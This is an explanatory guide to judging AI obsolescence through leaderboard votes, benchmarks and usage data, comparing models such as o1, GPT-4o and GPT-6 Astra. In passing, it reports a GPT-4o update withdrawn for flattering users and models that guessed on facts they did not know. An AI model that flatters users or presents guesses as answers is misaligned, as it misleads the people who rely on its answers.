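# How to judge whether two-year-old AI systems are obsolete: indicators of capability progress beyond generated media

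## What "obsolete" can mean, and which systems to compare

An AI system becomes obsolete when newer systems leave people little reason to keep using it. This can happen to any kind of AI, including programs that write text and code, image and video generators, speech recognisers and self-driving cars. The question of obsolescence comes up often because developers replace their products quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released new flagships, the strongest models they sell, during ten days in November 2026. Someone who still uses a system from late 2024, or relies on a study of one, needs a way to judge how much its age matters.

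Most people judge AI-generated pictures and video by looking at them. The best-known example is a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, posted by a Reddit user in 2023. His face was stiff and distorted, and the pasta seemed to move by itself. People have asked new video generators for the same scene ever since. The Greek news site Flash.gr, in *Δύο videos του Wil Smith με διαφορά 3 χρόνων*, found the motion smoother in the 2024 attempts, though many signs still showed that they were computer-made. It thought viewers who know little about AI might never recognise the February 2026 version as artificial. The same month, the Turkish portal Mynet, in *Sadece 3 yıl sürdü! Yapay zekanın geldiği son nokta izleyenleri korkuttu*, reported over 4 million views for a video that shows the versions from 2023 to 2026 side by side.

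The Croatian daily 24sata explained in *Znate li kakve veze ima Will Smith koji jede špagete* why a clip of someone eating spaghetti exposes flaws in AI video: the shot combines many thin, shiny, bending strands with fast movement, and everything touches fingers, lips, teeth and a fork. A mistake in any of these is immediately visible. This explanation seems right, because every viewer knows how a hand or a mouth should look and can judge the clip in a second. But 24sata also conceded that this is not a scientific test, and whoever posts such a comparison chooses the clips.

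Text and code give no such signal. The AIME, a competition exam for American high-school students, has fifteen problems, each with a whole number as its answer, so a wrong answer can look as plausible as the right one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, the company's general chat model of May 2024, solved about 12% of the 2024 problems. Without the answer key, a reader would have had to redo the mathematics to find the errors. A program's faults appear only when it runs, and often only on the one unusual input that breaks it.

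The newest systems have hidden flaws too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis examined two models that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding-related test because it more often left out key facts, which readers can easily miss. When the models did not know the answer to a factual question, the firm found that Astra guessed 59% of the time and Sol 55%. So visible flaws make a system seem outdated sooner than hidden ones do, mainly because millions of people notice them without trying. An old model's wrong answers may be just as far behind, but nobody notices until someone tests for them.

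### Three different claims

People use "obsolete" for at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A system *looks dated* when people compare its output side by side with current output and judge it worse. A café's poster from a 2024 image generator may look dated to every customer who sees it next to a poster from a current one. A system is *outperformed* when a newer one does measurably better on the tasks people used the old one for. For example, a bookkeeper might check the totals from two AI assistants against the receipts and find that the newer assistant gets more of them right. A system is *dominated* when a newer one is at least as good on every task measured and costs no more. If a new translation service matches the old one on every kind of document and charges less, customers have no reason to keep the old one for its quality or price.

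OpenAI's own tests from September 2024 show that a newer model can far outperform an older one on some tasks without making it look dated on others. The company asked human trainers to choose between anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early release of its first "reasoning" model. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but they did not prefer it on some language tasks.

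An older system can also score lower on average than its successor but still be better at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same per unit of text as GPT-6.1 Sol and scores 2 points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, but 3 points lower on the same firm's index of coding agents. A programmer who uses GPT-6.1 Sol therefore has a reason to keep it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, comes much closer to being dominated. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, scored 5 points higher on the Intelligence Index, matched it on the coding index and cost 20% less per unit of text. Strict dominance would require the newer system to do at least as well on every individual test, which two composite scores cannot show. But few readers could probably tell which of the two had drafted a letter, so a system can be nearly dominated within three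 months without its output seeming dated.

Conversely, people may prefer a newer answer for its layout or tone when both answers contain the same facts. An image generator whose pictures everyone finds dated may still be worth keeping because it runs free of charge on its owner's computer. There can be reasons to keep an older system even when a newer one dominates it, because domination covers only performance and price. TecAdmin notes, for instance, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a setting that some existing software sends to older Claude models, so a firm may have to rewrite code before it can switch.

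### The terms used in measuring

The *frontier* is the best published result of any system at a given date. It moves often. In November 2026, the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65. The frontier also differs by subject. On the measure Lee used in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

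A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Two years is long enough for both problems to arise. OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that MATH and GSM8K, two widely used mathematics benchmarks, no longer separated the best models. On a test hard enough for today's best models, an old model may score close to zero.

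Similarly, viewers can't rank two successive video generators at a glance once both produce footage that looks authentic. Novak (2026), in *A16Z Brags That Its AI Is Great for Poisoning the Internet*, described an AI-generated video of 1990s schoolchildren that passes for authentic footage unless the viewer inspects it closely.

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory and limits on effort. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark were finished 1.9 times faster, but this figure combines the effects of both changes. The previous model might have achieved some of that speedup with the new harness. Such differences are common enough that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists nonstandard prompting among the reasons why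 comparisons between models are unreliable.

Language models read and write text in pieces called *tokens*, and developers pay for each token they send (input) and receive (output). GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a job because models differ in how many tokens they use for it. OpenAI claims better results from fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, excluding those used to produce each answer.

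### Choices that settle the verdict in advance

Whether an old system seems obsolete depends largely on which new system it is compared with. Comparing the flagship models of each period shows how much the best available performance has changed. A buyer with a fixed budget would rather compare models of similar price, and someone who runs models on their own machine would compare models of similar size, which developers of downloadable models often include in the name. Google's Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) and Gemma 4 31B (April 2026), for example, are similar in size, with 27 and 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

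A poorly chosen comparison can hide progress. On the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, GPT-5.5 Instant of May 2026 scores about the same as the full version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from December 2024. Comparing only those two would suggest no progress in seventeen months, but the standard GPT-5.5, released two weeks before Instant, scores far higher. Systems matched on price may also stop matching when prices change. TecAdmin lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens until 30 November 2026 and at $4 afterwards.

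An old system's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how its answers are chosen from them. The same o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. With 50 submissions per problem, chosen by a selection strategy, it scored 213 points. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

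Testing the old system as its users had it in 2024 therefore shows how much better off people are now. Giving it current tools and a generous budget shows how much of the improvement lies in the newer model itself. Both tests are fair, but comparing an old model in its original harness with a new one in the latest harness shows only the overall improvement, and people often read the result as if it also showed how much came from the model.

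Launch-day comparisons need particular care. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. OpenAI compared the two models at different effort settings, and based Astra's score on 122 tasks but Fable's on 113.

The difficulty of the task may matter most. In OpenAI's table, GPT-4o scores 88.0% and o1 scores 90.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On AIME, a math competition, they score 9.3% and 74.4%. The gap between the two models is therefore about 3 points on one exam and 65 on the other. The text of the same announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, so any single figure is best treated as approximate. A person who mostly asks for recipes and polite emails could find the older model adequate, while a person with competition problems would find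 it of little use. Testing a model on typical requests therefore reveals little about how it handles the hardest ones, and vice versa.

### The standing pair, and the break of September 2024

For text and code, a sensible old system is o1, which OpenAI released on 17 December 2024 and which then held the top score on Epoch AI's index. GPT-6 Astra, released about twenty and a half months later, can represent current systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it a "generational leap", a seller's description that needs to be checked by measurement. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 23 months after o1, fits a two-year comparison better, so its results should be used where they exist, but outside testers have had ten weeks longer with GPT-6 Astra. Comparing only OpenAI models keeps the product line constant. It probably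 makes the comparison only slightly less general, given that Stanford HAI found the top models of four companies within 25 points of one another in public voting in March 2026.

GPT-4o, the alternative starting point, is a different kind of system. Earlier chat models had improved mostly through more training on text, and they began replying immediately. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. It trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this made them better at breaking a problem into parts, catching mistakes and trying another approach when one failed. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and, separately, with more computing time spent on each answer. The second effect was new and important for comparing systems, because the same model could now perform better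 if its user let it work longer.

The pace of progress also changed. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the record-setting models and found a rise of 14 index points a year for reasoning models, against 6 for those without reasoning. Choosing a starting model a few months earlier or later therefore makes a large difference. GPT-4o scores 128.8, o1-preview 135.8 and o1 142.7, a rise of nearly 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, which is as much as the frontier has since gained in a typical year. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, about 37 points above GPT-4o and 23 above o1. Starting from GPT-4o instead of o1 lengthens the interval by about a third but widens the gap by about 60%.

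Either starting point is valid. Starting from GPT-4o measures the introduction of reasoning and all progress since, which suits someone who used an ordinary chatbot in 2024 and hasn't tried one since. Starting from o1 measures only what two years of refinement added. Anyone who claims that "AI from two years ago" is obsolete should name the model and say whether it is a reasoning model, because the best non-reasoning system of December 2024 scored seven or eight points below o1 in the same month. The choice between reasoning and non-reasoning is disappearing for newer systems, since some current flagships, including Claude Fable 5.2, do not let users switch reasoning off.

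### The order of the work

With the systems chosen, the measurements build on one another.

1. Show people old and new outputs without labels, and see whether those who have both keep using the old system. Their preferences can establish that it looks dated. They cannot settle accuracy, since voters miss the flaws that need checking.
2. Run the old system on current benchmarks, with harness and effort stated. This can show that it is outperformed on those tasks.
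3. Put both systems on a common scale, which gives the size of the gap when no single benchmark suits the two of them.
4. Measure how long a job each can complete and what the finished work is worth. A system may be outperformed on exam questions and still do a particular paid job as well as ever.
5. Find the cheapest current system that matches the old one on every task measured. If it costs no more, the old system is dominated.
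6. Estimate how much training compute developers would now need to match the old system. The answer helps to explain falling prices, though it proves none of the three claims.
7. Compare text and code with images, video, speech and physical systems last, and only on measures that mean the same thing in each. A preference vote on video and an exam score in mathematics do not share a unit.

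## Asking people: blind comparisons and continued use

Arena has the best-known collection of blind votes on AI systems. The website began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees unnamed answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had gathered 9.2 million votes on 427 text models, from the chatbots of early 2023 to that month's flagship models. The site lists old and new models in one table, so anyone can check whether people find the older models' answers worse.

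### How votes become a win rate

A model's share of wins depends partly on its opponents. One that mostly meets weak models will win often without being especially good. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every system one rating and adjusts all the ratings together until the win rates they predict match the votes as closely as possible. If the new system's rating is d points above the old one's, then

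P(new wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A system is expected to win 50% of comparisons against one with the same rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, 80% with a lead of 242 points, and 91% with a lead of 400 points. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave them unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same table.

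The method can also compare systems that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the votes between them. Comparisons across two years often depend on such chains, because the site may have removed the old model before adding the new one. The calculation assumes that differences in strength add up in this way, but people's preferences may not follow that pattern. Voters could prefer A to B for its brevity and B to C for its accuracy, yet still prefer C to A for its friendliness.

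Sampling error hardly affects a comparison across two years, though it can determine which of two current flagships leads the table. Arena gives a margin of ±10 points for a model with 4,273 votes and ±3 for one with 84,375. An error of 10 points changes the expected win rate in an even contest by only about one and a half percentage points.

Ties make a win rate harder to interpret. In Arena's table without ties, the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes than in the full table, which suggests that voters see no clear winner in about one comparison in four. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a 64% win rate could consist of 51.5% wins, 25% ties and 23.5% losses, so the old system would have done at least as well in nearly half of the comparisons.

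### Where the systems of 2024 stand

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the table of 22 November 2026 with 1,527 points. OpenAI's o1 ranked 168th, and the original GPT-4o ranked 236th. Arena's overview gives scores only for the leaders and some cheaper models. It omits o1's score, which almost certainly lies between 1,305, the score of IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, and 1,436, the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

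Gemini 4 Carbon therefore leads o1 by 91 to 222 points, which implies that it would win 63% to 78% of votes against o1. GPT-4o would do worse than o1, but its score is probably also above Granite's, so the same upper limit applies. By this measure, o1 looks dated in most comparisons, but it would still win 22% to 37% of votes against the model the site's visitors like best, which is a lot for a system almost two years old.

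The ranks make the decline look much steeper than this. The top fifteen models lie within 34 points of one another, so Gemini 4 Carbon would beat the fifteenth only about 55% of the time. With hundreds of models packed this closely, an old model can fall dozens of places by losing a few points. A rank of 168th mostly reflects how many models developers have released since the old model came out.

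GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch AI's capability index but is not among the top fifteen, so its score can be no higher than the fifteenth model's 1,493. Even if o1 scored only 1,305, Astra would win no more than 75% of votes against it. Much of what OpenAI added in two years of development evidently does not show in the answers to an ordinary visitor's request.

### Easy questions hide part of the gap

Arena describes its text table as a ranking for "everyday chat". Many everyday requests are easy enough for both systems to answer well, and a vote between two good answers is close to random. Suppose 70% of requests are this easy, and the new system wins 90% of the votes on the other 30%. Its overall win rate would be only 62%, equivalent to a lead of about 85 points, compared with about 380 points on the harder requests alone.

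Arena tries to separate hard requests from easy ones. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an "Expert" category, added in November 2025, that selects requests for their depth of reasoning and specificity. Only 5.5% of all requests qualify, compared with about a third for the broader "Hard" category. Arena reports that the expert requests distinguish more sharply between models, so the expert table is the better guide for anyone who uses AI for difficult professional work.

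*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users asking typical questions, rather than how a system performs in long tasks with real consequences. This objection seems right when voters cannot check the answer, as with a proof or a tax calculation. It seems less convincing for a poem or a polite refusal to a wedding invitation, where the reader's opinion is most of what matters.

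### Tone, length and layout

Voters may also favour longer answers, headings and lists, whatever the content. Arena usually corrects for this by estimating how much each feature raises a model's chance of winning and removing that effect from the ratings. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting scored 1,508 in Arena's table without this correction and 1,491 with it. In an even contest, a 17-point difference changes the chance of winning by between two and three percentage points.

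A correction of this kind can remove too much. A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers something the shorter one left out, and the fit does not easily separate useful length from padding. So it makes sense to look at both the corrected and uncorrected tables. If an old system is far behind in the uncorrected table but only slightly behind in the corrected one, it probably lags more in presentation than in content.

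Friendliness may also affect rankings. Arena has noted that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones and has examined whether this improves their ranking. If it does, part of the gap between 2024 and 2026 models comes from a change in manner, which users of the older models could partly reproduce by asking for it.

Two more biases came to light after Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into blind comparisons in March 2026. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for both the same way it did for style. Neither bias has much to do with a model's age, but both show how easily something other than quality can influence a vote.

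### Scores from different dates do not compare

An old model's score from when it was new cannot be reliably compared with a current model's score, because a model's score can change after release. One example is ChatGPT-4o Latest, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in its chat product. Its 26 March 2025 version scored 1,407 that April, according to a table reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. By the autumn, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed the same version at 1,440. A dated version does not change, so the 33-point gain must have come from new votes, new opponents or a new way of calculating scores.

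Old and new scores should therefore come from the same copy of the table. Arena also publishes a dataset of its past leaderboards with their dates, so readers can check how a system's position changed from month to month.

Even within one copy, the old system's votes may be older than the new system's. The chats that Arena started to convert into comparisons in 2026 tend to contain longer and harder requests, and more programming. A model that had left the site by then was rated on an easier mix of requests. This probably inflates old models' ratings, since they faced fewer of the requests on which a newer model would have beaten them.

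### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised a more serious challenge in April 2025. It examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025, and concluded that the site's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to the operator that one of them appeared too rarely. That gave them an interest in the outcome, though it also explains how they came to notice the problem.

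Their main complaint was that some developers could test many unreleased versions in private and then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. Some of the resulting advantage is luck. If a developer tests 27 identical copies of one model, each with a margin of ±10 points, the highest score will on average be about 10 points too high. An error that small would hardly affect a comparison across two years. But real test versions differ, and a developer can use the votes to find the one whose manner visitors like best.

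Llama 4's launch score, for example, overstated the quality of the model people could actually use. Meta had customised the version that did well on the site to appeal to voters, and the site's operator said, in a statement Willison quotes, that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning and ranked lower. The standard Llama 4 Maverick ranked 260th in November 2026.

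Singh and colleagues also found that the large companies received more data from the site. They estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. They also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows that a developer can improve considerably at Arena-style requests by training on them, but not how much any company gained this way or whether its models improved at other work too.

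LMArena, the operator, rejected much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and gave a figure of 40.9%. It said the calculation had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models, a narrower group. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

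LMArena also denied that private testing could raise a score by 100 points or more, saying that the numbers behind this claim were unrelated to its site. The two sides disagree less about the facts of private testing than about what they mean. According to The Decoder, LMArena said it was a good thing if developers used such tests to suit the preferences of millions of people. In a reply that Willison quotes and found disappointing, it also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. That rule prevents a developer from advertising an unreleased model's score, but the developer can still use the scores to choose which model to release. The chosen version may well be the one voters like best, but that isn't evidence that it is the best at anything else.

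Since September 2025, Arena has marked a newly released model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model there anonymously, and the label stays until enough new votes have come in. The new votes remove the advantage that came from luck, but not the advantage that came from tuning the model to please voters.

The finding most relevant to old systems received less attention. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as silently removed from circulation, while the official list had only 47. A removed model stays in the table but collects no new votes, so its rating against later models depends entirely on the chains of comparisons described above. Singh and colleagues argue that this can violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry method. Open models are the most affected, making up 64% of the silent removals. An implied win rate for o1 against a model of late 2026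 is therefore an estimate, and direct votes on the two would be better evidence. Comparing two models from the same company may help a little, since both probably had similar access to private testing and data.

### The same recording in better company

Many tests of speech and images ask people to mark each sample on a scale, commonly from 1 to 5, rather than choose between two. The average is called a mean opinion score. Listeners adjust their marks to whatever else they hear, so a 4 from 2024 does not necessarily mean the same as a 4 from 2026.

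For *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), Erica Cooper and Junichi Yamagishi had listeners rate samples from 187 systems in one large test. The systems came from past public competitions and had been built over more than a decade. Within each competition, the new listeners ranked the systems in much the same order as the original listeners had.

Listeners' marks are less stable. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), Cooper and Yamagishi studied listeners' tendency to use the whole scale regardless of how good or bad the samples are. They ran a series of listening tests, each limited to fewer, higher-quality systems than the last. If every voice in a test is good, the least good one still tends to get a low mark. A recording that scored a 4 among the robotic voices of its day would probably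 score lower among current ones.

A fall in an old system's average mark between two tests is therefore weak evidence that people have become dissatisfied with it, because the better samples in the later test may account for the whole difference. Pairwise votes avoid this problem because nobody has to decide what a mark of 4 means. But voters compare the old output with something better, which most users of an old system never do. A listener who is happy with the voice in a 2024 navigation app may find it dated only after hearing a new one.

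### What happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o

People with access to both systems also show which one they prefer by which one they keep using. The best-known case began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the standard model in ChatGPT, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the way GPT-4o responded, and others missed its warmer tone and said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did so.

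Blind votes give some support to the protest, which could otherwise be dismissed as nostalgia. That autumn, LMArena still ranked ChatGPT-4o Latest joint second with 1,440 points, level with or just behind the best models available. Arena's November 2026 table ranks it 101st, ahead of GPT-5 at its high setting (113th) and GPT-5 Chat (126th). Adjacent ranks in this part of the table are about one point apart on average, so the advantage is probably small. Still, people who did not know which model they were reading liked GPT-4o's answers at least as much as those of its replacement.

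These votes do not show that GPT-4o was as capable as GPT-5. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and voters may reward agreeable answers as users do. GPT-5 could lose a vote on how to console a friend even if it is better at mathematics and programming.

The name "GPT-4o" also covers several different models. The May and August 2024 versions ranked 236th and 251st in the same table, well over a hundred places below the March 2025 version. Willison noted at the time that the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" could point to a different model without warning. Most of the people who protested were therefore defending a model that OpenAI had improved only months earlier, so their attachment is weak evidence that a chatbot from early 2024 would still satisfy anyone.

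OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. The share was small partly because the figure covers all users, while only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o, and they had to change the setting themselves. Most people probably used the default model without ever comparing it with GPT-4o.

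The people who did choose GPT-4o are more informative, because they could use the newer models under the same subscription and still went back to it. For them it was not obsolete, although it may have been for the other 99.9%. A figure for only those paying subscribers who had tried both would have been far more useful, but OpenAI did not give one.

### Retirement by the supplier

When a developer switches a model off, its use falls to zero even if people still want it. Developers often do this to save money or avoid the effort of running several models at once. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its service for software developers that July, because the cheaper GPT-4.1 performed similarly on many tasks. Months later, visitors to LMArena still ranked GPT-4.5 joint first.

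Suppliers' schedules for retiring systems vary a good deal. Google was retiring a preview of Gemini 2.0 Pro in April 2025, about two months after its release, because Gemini 2.5 had replaced it. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus available to software developers from March 2024 until January 2026 and gave six months' notice before withdrawing it. Suppliers withdraw many systems before they are two years old, so customers who might have kept using them have to switch.

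A developer cannot withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a suitable computer can still run Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, and a person who stops using it has usually chosen to. Continued use of downloadable models is better evidence about obsolescence than continued use of models that only their developers can run, but it is harder to count because nobody sees what happens on private computers.

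A newer method is to record how people behave while they work with a system. In June 2026, Arena opened a separate leaderboard for agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a file browser or a command line. It uses signals such as whether people download the resulting file, express disapproval, ask for another attempt or have to correct the system. These signals measure usefulness more directly than a vote on a single answer, because the person wanted the work done and reacted to the result.

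These measures are easy to get wrong, however. Arena originally measured how well a system responded to correction by checking whether it fixed a mistake immediately after the user pointed it out. This gave error-prone systems many chances to earn credit and gave none to a system that got things right the first time. In September 2026 Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge, partly because the newest models needed correcting less often than others. Their lower correction rate is some evidence that newer systems outperform older ones in actual use. But almost all the models on this leaderboard date from 2026, so it cannot yet show how often someone working with o1 would have had to correct it.

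## Testing the old system on current benchmarks

A benchmark with an answer key catches errors that voters miss, so it can show whether newer systems outperform an old one, and on which tasks. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On one set of puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scores 95%, while o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing time on each answer, scored about 1%. On an older set of similar puzzles, Astra's lead is about half as large.

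### Setting up a fair comparison

The test has to be of the right difficulty. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how well a single question separates the leading systems as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how well developers or their models already know the question. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals capability and falls on either side, so questions that are far too easy or too hard add almost nothing. Two systems released two years apart have different values of c, so a test comparing them needs questions spread across the range between those values. If either system scores near 0% or 100%, the test cannot measure the full gap, and estimating it requires statistically combining several overlapping tests.

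Both systems should then run in the same harness with the same limit on effort. Published scores often don't meet this condition, even when they appear in the same table. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the institute raised the token limit on this mathematics test tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. It re-ran only some recent, high-performing models, so an older model's score may come from the lower limit. Connection failures can also count as wrong answers. They affected 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model scored 2%, or one solved problem. If the developer still offers the old system, running it again is safer than copying its published score.

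Each score also needs a margin of error. For a share p of n tasks solved, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19% on 48 problems has a standard error of 6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. The same model can also solve different problems from one run to the next. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. A lead of one or two problems on a test this small is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

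The last check is for contamination, which means that a system's training data contained the test's tasks or answers.

### Ten points can be a little or a lot

Percentage points are a poor measure of how much a system has improved. The table shows three gains of ten points each. The odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one, or p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers that are right.

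| Old and new score | Change in errors | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 50 to 40 per 100 tasks, a fifth fewer | 1.5 times higher |
| 89% to 99% | 11 to 1 per 100 tasks, 91% fewer | 12 times higher |
| 1% to 11% | 99 to 89 per 100 tasks, a tenth fewer | 12 times higher |

Someone who has to find and correct every mistake in 1,000 documents would have 110 to correct at 89% accuracy and 10 at 99%. For that person, the error rate is the most useful figure. But when accuracy rises from 1% to 11%, the error rate falls only from 99% to 89%, even though the system solves eleven times as many tasks. The odds of success rise sharply in both cases.

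Both figures become unreliable close to 0% or 100%, where a few faulty questions can outweigh the system's real errors. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to make two errors in every 100 tasks. Stanford HAI cites a review that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on one set of mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K. The label on its chart, "Precision@50", suggests that these are shares of the 50 most suspicious questions in each test, so the rates for whole tests are probably lower.

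### ARC-AGI-2: from about 1% to 95%

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the puzzles, launched the second version, ARC-AGI-2, on 24 March 2025. For each task, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, and the average member of the human panel solved 60% of the tasks. ARC Prize estimated from partial results that o1-pro scored 1%, or about one task in a set of 120.

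OpenAI's own table and ARC Prize's *Results* both list GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%. The GPT-6.2 models reached 95.8% in November 2026, a difference of one task in 120, which is well within the margin of error. Scores rose quickly but not instantly. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, scored 37.6%.

On the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, o1-pro scored about 50% and Astra 98.5%, so the odds of a right answer rose about 66-fold. On ARC-AGI-2, the odds rose about 1,900-fold between the same two systems, but that figure would have been about half as large if o1-pro had solved one more task. Neither ratio is a good measure of the two-year gap. The scores do show that o1-pro could solve almost none of the newer puzzles and that Astra solves nearly all of them.

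ARC Prize found that the reasoning systems of early 2025 could reliably discover a single rule, but struggled when several rules interacted or when the context determined which one applied. An office that uses o1 to check housing benefit applications against interacting conditions might run into the same weakness. It would have to test that on its own applications, because they are very different from the benchmark's coloured-grid puzzles.

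Newer models do not necessarily score higher. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which ARC Prize lists under October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. o1-pro, which is almost two years older, scored about twice as high on ARC-AGI-1.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: a repaired test

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems with checkable answers. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had solved 6.3% of Tier 4 and most leading models none. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% by the end of September 2026.

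The problems changed in between, when a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 of the original 50. Two of the remaining 43 are public, which leaves 41 for testing. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of them.

The corrections cannot account for most of the rise. In the most extreme case, o4-mini answered all 12 corrected problems properly and received no credit for any of them. Adding those to the three it did solve would give it 15 of 41, or 37%, which still leaves a gap of 61 points.

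The FrontierMath Tier 4 results are weaker evidence about systems from late 2024 than they appear. Tier 4 came out about half a year after o1, and o4-mini is a later model. A 2024 system would probably have scored zero or close to it, but we would be inferring that from its successors' results. Hardly anyone bought a chatbot for research mathematics, so a low score would matter little to most users.

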